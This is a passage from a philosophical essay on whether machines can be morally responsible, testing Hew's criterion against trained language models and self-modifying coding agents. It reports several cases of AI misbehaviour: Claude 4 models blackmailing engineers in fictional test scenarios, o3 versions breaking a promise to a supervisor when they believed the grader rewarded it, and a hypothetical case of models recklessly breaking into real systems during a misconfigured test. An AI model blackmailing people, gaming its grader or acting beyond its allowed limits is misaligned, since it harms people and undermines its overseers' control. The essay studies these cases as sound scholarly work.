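Hew comes closer to defending "full" responsibility when he considers whether responsibility dwindles as machines build further machines over many generations. He imagines people who activate a machine without being able to predict what it will build. He says they seem to gain total responsibility for the product because they chose to use the machine. If they then learned that it had worked through a long series of hidden intermediate machines, it would be strange for this discovery to relieve them of part of their responsibility. Hew admits that the strangeness is not an outright contradiction.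 A bigger weakness is that the example assumes that people who choose to use an unpredictable machine are totally responsible for the result, and Matthias would reject that assumption.

In the passage Hew quotes from Aristotle, an action can be involuntary because of compulsion or ignorance. Hew bases his criterion on compulsion and applies it to the machine, but the responsibility gap arises mainly from people's ignorance. Hakli and Mäkelä make a similar point in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, where they describe the problem using two traditional conditions, control and knowledge. They add that treating people as a group may not help, because designers, owners and users can lack the necessary knowledge and control collectively as well as individually. They also deny that a robot could be even partly responsible, so a philosopher can fully accept Hew's verdict on machines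 and still have to worry about the gap.

People who choose to use a risky machine are at least responsible for taking the risk, and if they were reckless, it is easy to blame them for the harm. But a hospital might adopt a diagnostic system because it makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, test it carefully, and still have a patient die because of an error that nobody could have foreseen. The hospital may owe the family an explanation and compensation even if nobody there deserves blame. Hew cannot count these obligations as responsibility, since he defines responsibility as deserving praise or blame. His reply therefore leaves a responsibility gap, though a smaller one than Matthias suggests.

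Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2012 that a person of high standing could volunteer in advance to take responsibility for a military robot, in return for social prestige. Hew does not contest the proposal, which is a little surprising, because nobody needs to volunteer if people already hold full responsibility for every such robot.

Among later writers, Amanda Sharkey takes a view close to Hew's. She holds that people always remain responsible for a machine because people were involved in making it. Matthias told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. This makes the gap partly a problem of power, and better enforcement might reduce it even if the machines stayed just as unpredictable. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats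 moral responsibility as a role within a system of people and technology, and distributes it among human and artificial agents. Hew could agree to give a machine the job of checking for errors, but he would deny that having the job makes it blameworthy when it misses one, so this proposal would not settle who deserves blame.

### A hypothetical cybersecurity test

A hypothetical case shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a company tests how well its AI models can break into computer systems. It tells the models that they are in a simulation, but a misconfiguration has connected them to the internet, and they enter other organisations' real systems. The models discount evidence that their surroundings are real and pursue their tasks recklessly, though they do not try to conceal anything.

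Hew has not given a verdict on this case, so applying his procedure to it is only an illustration. If the models fail his criterion, they deserve no blame, and "recklessly" describes a fault in a product. Responsibility then goes to the people at the ends of the chains, including those who designed the models' training and those who wrote the test instructions. If "supplier" is read broadly enough to cover whoever places and arms a mousetrap, responsibility also goes to those who set up the test environment and those who decided to run the tests.

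Hew's procedure does not divide the blame among them. He expected such cases to fall somewhere between a faulty machine used correctly and a working machine used incorrectly. Here the machine was faulty because it discounted the evidence, and people were also using it incorrectly because it was misconfigured.

A gap theorist would ask what each of these people could have known. If a routine check would have revealed the internet connection, whoever should have made that check was negligent, and there is no responsibility gap for the open connection. It is harder to say whether the people who trained the models could have foreseen that the models would explain away signs that the systems were real. Hew could answer that people test models because they do not know how the models will behave, so the testers chose to run an unpredictable machine. The gap theorist could reply that the testers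 knowingly accepted the risk of bad behaviour only inside a sealed environment.

Treating the people involved as a group may help more here than Hakli and Mäkelä would expect. Those who trained the models may have known how they tended to treat such evidence, and those who set up the tests could have found out that the connection was open. If so, the group had the knowledge needed to prevent the intrusions even if no single member did. The case for a responsibility gap would be stronger if the environment had been configured correctly and the models had found a way out that nobody had thought possible.

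## Whether trained models and self-modifying programs escape the criterion

Hew limited his thesis to foreseeable technologies, so it could have been true in 2014 and false now. He wrote before companies built large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous collections of writing, and before researchers had such models rewrite the software around them.

*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* discusses neural networks, which consist of units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Hew thought they "may offer a path" to a system that supplies its own rules, because the state of one unit could define the rules that other units use. He added that a network does not qualify if its states and weights come from training applied by humans. In a modern language model, the states of some units help determine how strongly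 others influence one another, but those states depend on weights produced by training that a company designed and ran. Hew would presumably count this as training applied by humans, even though nobody sets the weights by hand.

No published paper appears to apply Hew's criterion to language models, so the verdicts below extend his reasoning and are not his own. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, also denies that these models are morally responsible, but because their apparent intentions derive from data and they do not own their outputs as commitments. Keshet adds that random sampling is not choice, which would support Hew's argument too. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and although the source of that randomness is not human, it only selects among outputs that the model's rules already allow.

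### Tracing a language model's rules

Let S be the finished model, with its final weights. At least five things helped to produce those weights.

| Supplier | What it contributed | Where the chain leads |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The procedure that adjusts the weights | The engineers who wrote it |
| Text by people | Examples to learn from | The writers |
| Text by other models | More examples | Those models, then their own suppliers, and eventually people |
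| Reward signals | Scores that make some answers more likely in future | The grading program or model, then the people who built it |
| Written principles | A standard for writing or judging examples | The people who wrote them |

Every chain in the table reaches people after finitely many steps, so the model is not a moral agent under Hew's criterion. But some of what shapes a model does not come from people. Its training data may include temperature records, which depend on the weather as well as on whoever placed the thermometer. If the weather counts as a supplier, at least one chain never reaches a human.

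### What counts as a supplier

Hew defines a system's suppliers as the systems that gave it its rules, but does not say whether data or surroundings can be suppliers. A mouse that steps on a trap sets it off but gives it no rules. The difference between triggering a system and giving it rules is less clear when a machine learns, because what it senses can change the rules it later follows.

A small robot might learn how fast to turn its wheels on a frozen lake. A person wrote the learning program, but the speed the robot learns depends on the ice. If the ice counts as a supplier, the criterion no longer rules the robot out. Hew said the criterion excludes machine learning, but on this reading it would exclude almost no machine that learns from physical measurements.

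Counting data as a supplier also gives odd results under Hew's procedure, which assigns responsibility to the people at the ends of the chains. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in tests with fictional scenarios. The researchers think the models probably learned what to expect of AI systems from science fiction, in which many AIs behave badly. If those stories are suppliers, Hew's procedure makes their writers partly responsible for the blackmail.

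Hew could avoid both problems by counting only the mechanism that turns data into rules. This fits his survey, where he says that machine learning fails the criterion because a fixed, human-written program makes the changes. The robot and the language model would then fail too, and the novelists would have no responsibility. The drawback is that what a machine learns, and from where, would make no difference. A robot that had learned from the wilderness for a century would be treated the same as a new one.

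Another option is to count the people who choose the data or the surroundings, much as Hew counts whoever places a mousetrap. This works well if someone put the robot on the lake, but less well if the robot chose where to go or if a company collected more text than anyone could read.

### Behaviour that nobody asked for

Even if people supply the learning mechanism, they may not get the behaviour they want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for models that do whatever they believe is rewarded by their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. Such models are hard to distinguish from ones that try to do what their developers want, because graders mostly reward what developers want.

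The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred some behaviour f and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the preferences. If R is the rate at which a copy shows f, the gap is

R(grader wants f, other party wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other party wants f)

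A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. (For most results they used a version of this gap based on odds, which behaves better when rates are close to 0 or 100%.)

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They first tested harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

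In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what the documents said the grader rewarded, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted this.

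Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of training can also be hard to predict from its content. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in their tests, but its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. The researchers then got the same improvement with 3 million tokens (pieces of words) instead of about 85 million, using conversations in which the assistant only advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader assessment.

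Hew would probably answer as he answered Matthias, that the rules by which such machines learn are still fixed. A machine can follow a rule nobody could predict without having supplied that rule itself. In both studies, people chose the learning method for the models. The o3 result supports Hew in one respect, since a model that increasingly does whatever it predicts an outside grader will favor seems less self-governing.

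However, the result also undermines a step in Hew's argument. He says that a mousetrap acts entirely at the will of humans, and treats this as another way of saying that humans supplied all its rules. Both are true of a mousetrap, but o3 behaved against the wishes of the people who trained it. Hew can still say that o3's rules came from people, but not that it was carrying out their will, which is much of what makes the mousetrap example convincing.

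### Programs that rewrite themselves

In Hew's survey, self-modifying code fails the test because the section that makes the changes stays as a human wrote it. That is no longer true of every such program. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to write software) that also edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, which would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial.

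The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing. It starts with one agent and repeats a cycle:

1. Choose an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few descendants.
2. Have that agent study its own test results and write a modified copy of itself.
3. Test the copy, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One improvement was a better tool for editing files. The agents use this tool to edit their own code, so they had changed part of the mechanism for changing themselves. The language model, the tests and the procedure for choosing parents stayed fixed.

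A handwritten step that generated instructions for what each agent should improve also stayed fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed it in *Hyperagents*. Their reasoning resembles Hew's chain of suppliers. If one fixed program improves another, adding a third to improve the first only moves the fixed part up a level, and the same happens with every program added after that. They instead combined the part that does tasks and the part that makes modifications in a single program that can edit both. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes this system and the earlier Gödel Agent as making the modification procedure editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists several related systems, including one that improves its own tools while it works.

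The new system's score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. Its score for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 71%, though the first version scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The experiment most relevant to Hew's argument tested whether the program had become better at making improvements. The researchers took modifying parts that had developed on other tasks, stopped them from changing further, and had them produce programs for grading mathematics solutions. Within 50 rounds, the accuracy of the best grader rose by 62 percentage points, while the original modifying part produced no gain. The program's changes to its own rule-supplier had therefore made a large difference.

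It is less clear that the program escapes the criterion. The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents remained outside its control. Hew could divide the system into an editable program and a fixed supplier, as he did with self-modifying tables. But Zhang and colleagues point out that every working system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or its objective. If any fixed part were enough for the criterion to apply, no machine could escape it, and the thesis would no longer depend on what technology is foreseeable. Hew does not want that result, because he allows that the loop may be possible.

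A stronger reason for doubt is that no agent in these experiments literally rewrites itself. Each writes a modified copy, and the original stays in the archive. If every version is a separate system, its rules come from its ancestors and ultimately from the researchers, so the criterion applies. If the versions are stages of one system, that system supplies some of its own rules and the criterion does not apply. Hew has to treat an adult human as one system that persists through change, because otherwise she could not supply any of her own rules. He gives no reason to treat programs differently.

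Gudmunsen would probably still deny that these programs are autonomous. He sees artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce biological evolution in software, as the best hope for autonomous machines. This research partly grew out of that field, but people chose the tests that determine which variants are likely to have descendants, so people may still be the main source of what the programs do.

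### How much rewriting is enough

A toy program shows how little Hew's formal definition requires. Suppose a controller has two parts. Part A turns on the heating if the temperature falls below a degrees, and part B turns on a fan if the humidity rises above b per cent. Every midnight, A raises b by one if a is even and lowers it by one if a is odd. Every noon, B raises a by one if b is even and lowers it by one if b is odd.

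Each part now supplies part of the other's rule, so one chain runs A, B, A, B, … and never reaches a human. The programmer is also a supplier of both parts, but one endless chain is enough for the controller to meet the criterion. Any programmer could have built this controller in 2014. If it counts as the loop Hew had in mind, he was wrong to say it was beyond foreseeable technology.

Hew would surely reply that only two numbers change, while the instructions for changing them stay as the programmer wrote them. That reply is sensible, but it relies on the stricter standard in his advice to ethicists, that the rewritten components "cannot be attributed to a human", not on his definition.

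Hyperagents are an intermediate case. In experiments, the program gave itself a performance tracker and a memory for lessons from earlier attempts. No person designed either, but people supplied the language model that wrote them and the tests that selected them. Hew does not say whether all of a system's components must stop being attributable to people, or only some. If small changes are enough, his thesis was false when he published it. If no component supplied by people may remain, the thesis still holds, but his definition needs rewriting to say so.

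### Models that help to build their successors

Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagine agents that train new language models for themselves, but did not attempt this because of the cost. Models already help with training in a more modest way. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 draft users' dilemmas and rewrite the answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave, then trained Sonnet 4 further on the results. The model's rewriting had a large effect, since the rate of bad behaviour was 19% without it and about 1% with it.

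Hew rejects the idea that responsibility "dwindles away" over generations of machines, which would make people less and less responsible for the latest model. His reason is that a mousetrap is the same mousetrap however many simple machines helped to build it. The people who started the series are fully responsible for the mousetrap, but if each generation took away some responsibility, a long enough series would partly excuse them.

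This shows that the number of generations does not reduce responsibility by itself. But something else might decline over the generations, such as the builders' foresight. Suppose, as a crude illustration, that each generation preserves a fraction q of the builders' ability to foresee what the product will do. After n generations they have qⁿ of it left. For the mousetrap q = 1, so nothing is lost however large n is. If q = 0.9, only about 12% remains after 20 generations. Whether responsibility declines with foresight is open to dispute, but the mousetrap example cannot settle this because foresight never declines in it. Hew partly recognises this, since he offers the argument for cases where the end product is known. In his separate argument about unpredictable products, he assumes that responsibility is total.

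The problem hardly arises in current practice, because people intervene in every generation of models. Kutasov and colleagues designed the procedure that Claude followed, tested which steps mattered and decided what to train on. Each new model therefore has human suppliers only a step or two back, even if many earlier models contributed to it.

The problem would be serious if people started the first model and then let each model train and release the next without human checks. The chain back from the twentieth model would still be finite, so Hew's procedure would assign all responsibility to whoever started the series. It seems more plausible that those people deserve blame for starting something they could not supervise, but not all the blame for what the twentieth model does.

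Hew makes an exception for a later machine that rewrites an earlier one beyond recognition. He says responsibility has then been "redirected into an infinite loop" rather than dwindling. It is hard to see who would be responsible in that case. His procedure identifies responsible people only after the criterion has shown that the machine is not a moral agent, and the criterion does not show this for a loop. Yet a loop might fail to be a moral agent for some other reason, as the heating controller obviously does. If the controller broke down and someone froze, Hew's procedure would not identify anyone as responsible, not even the programmer.
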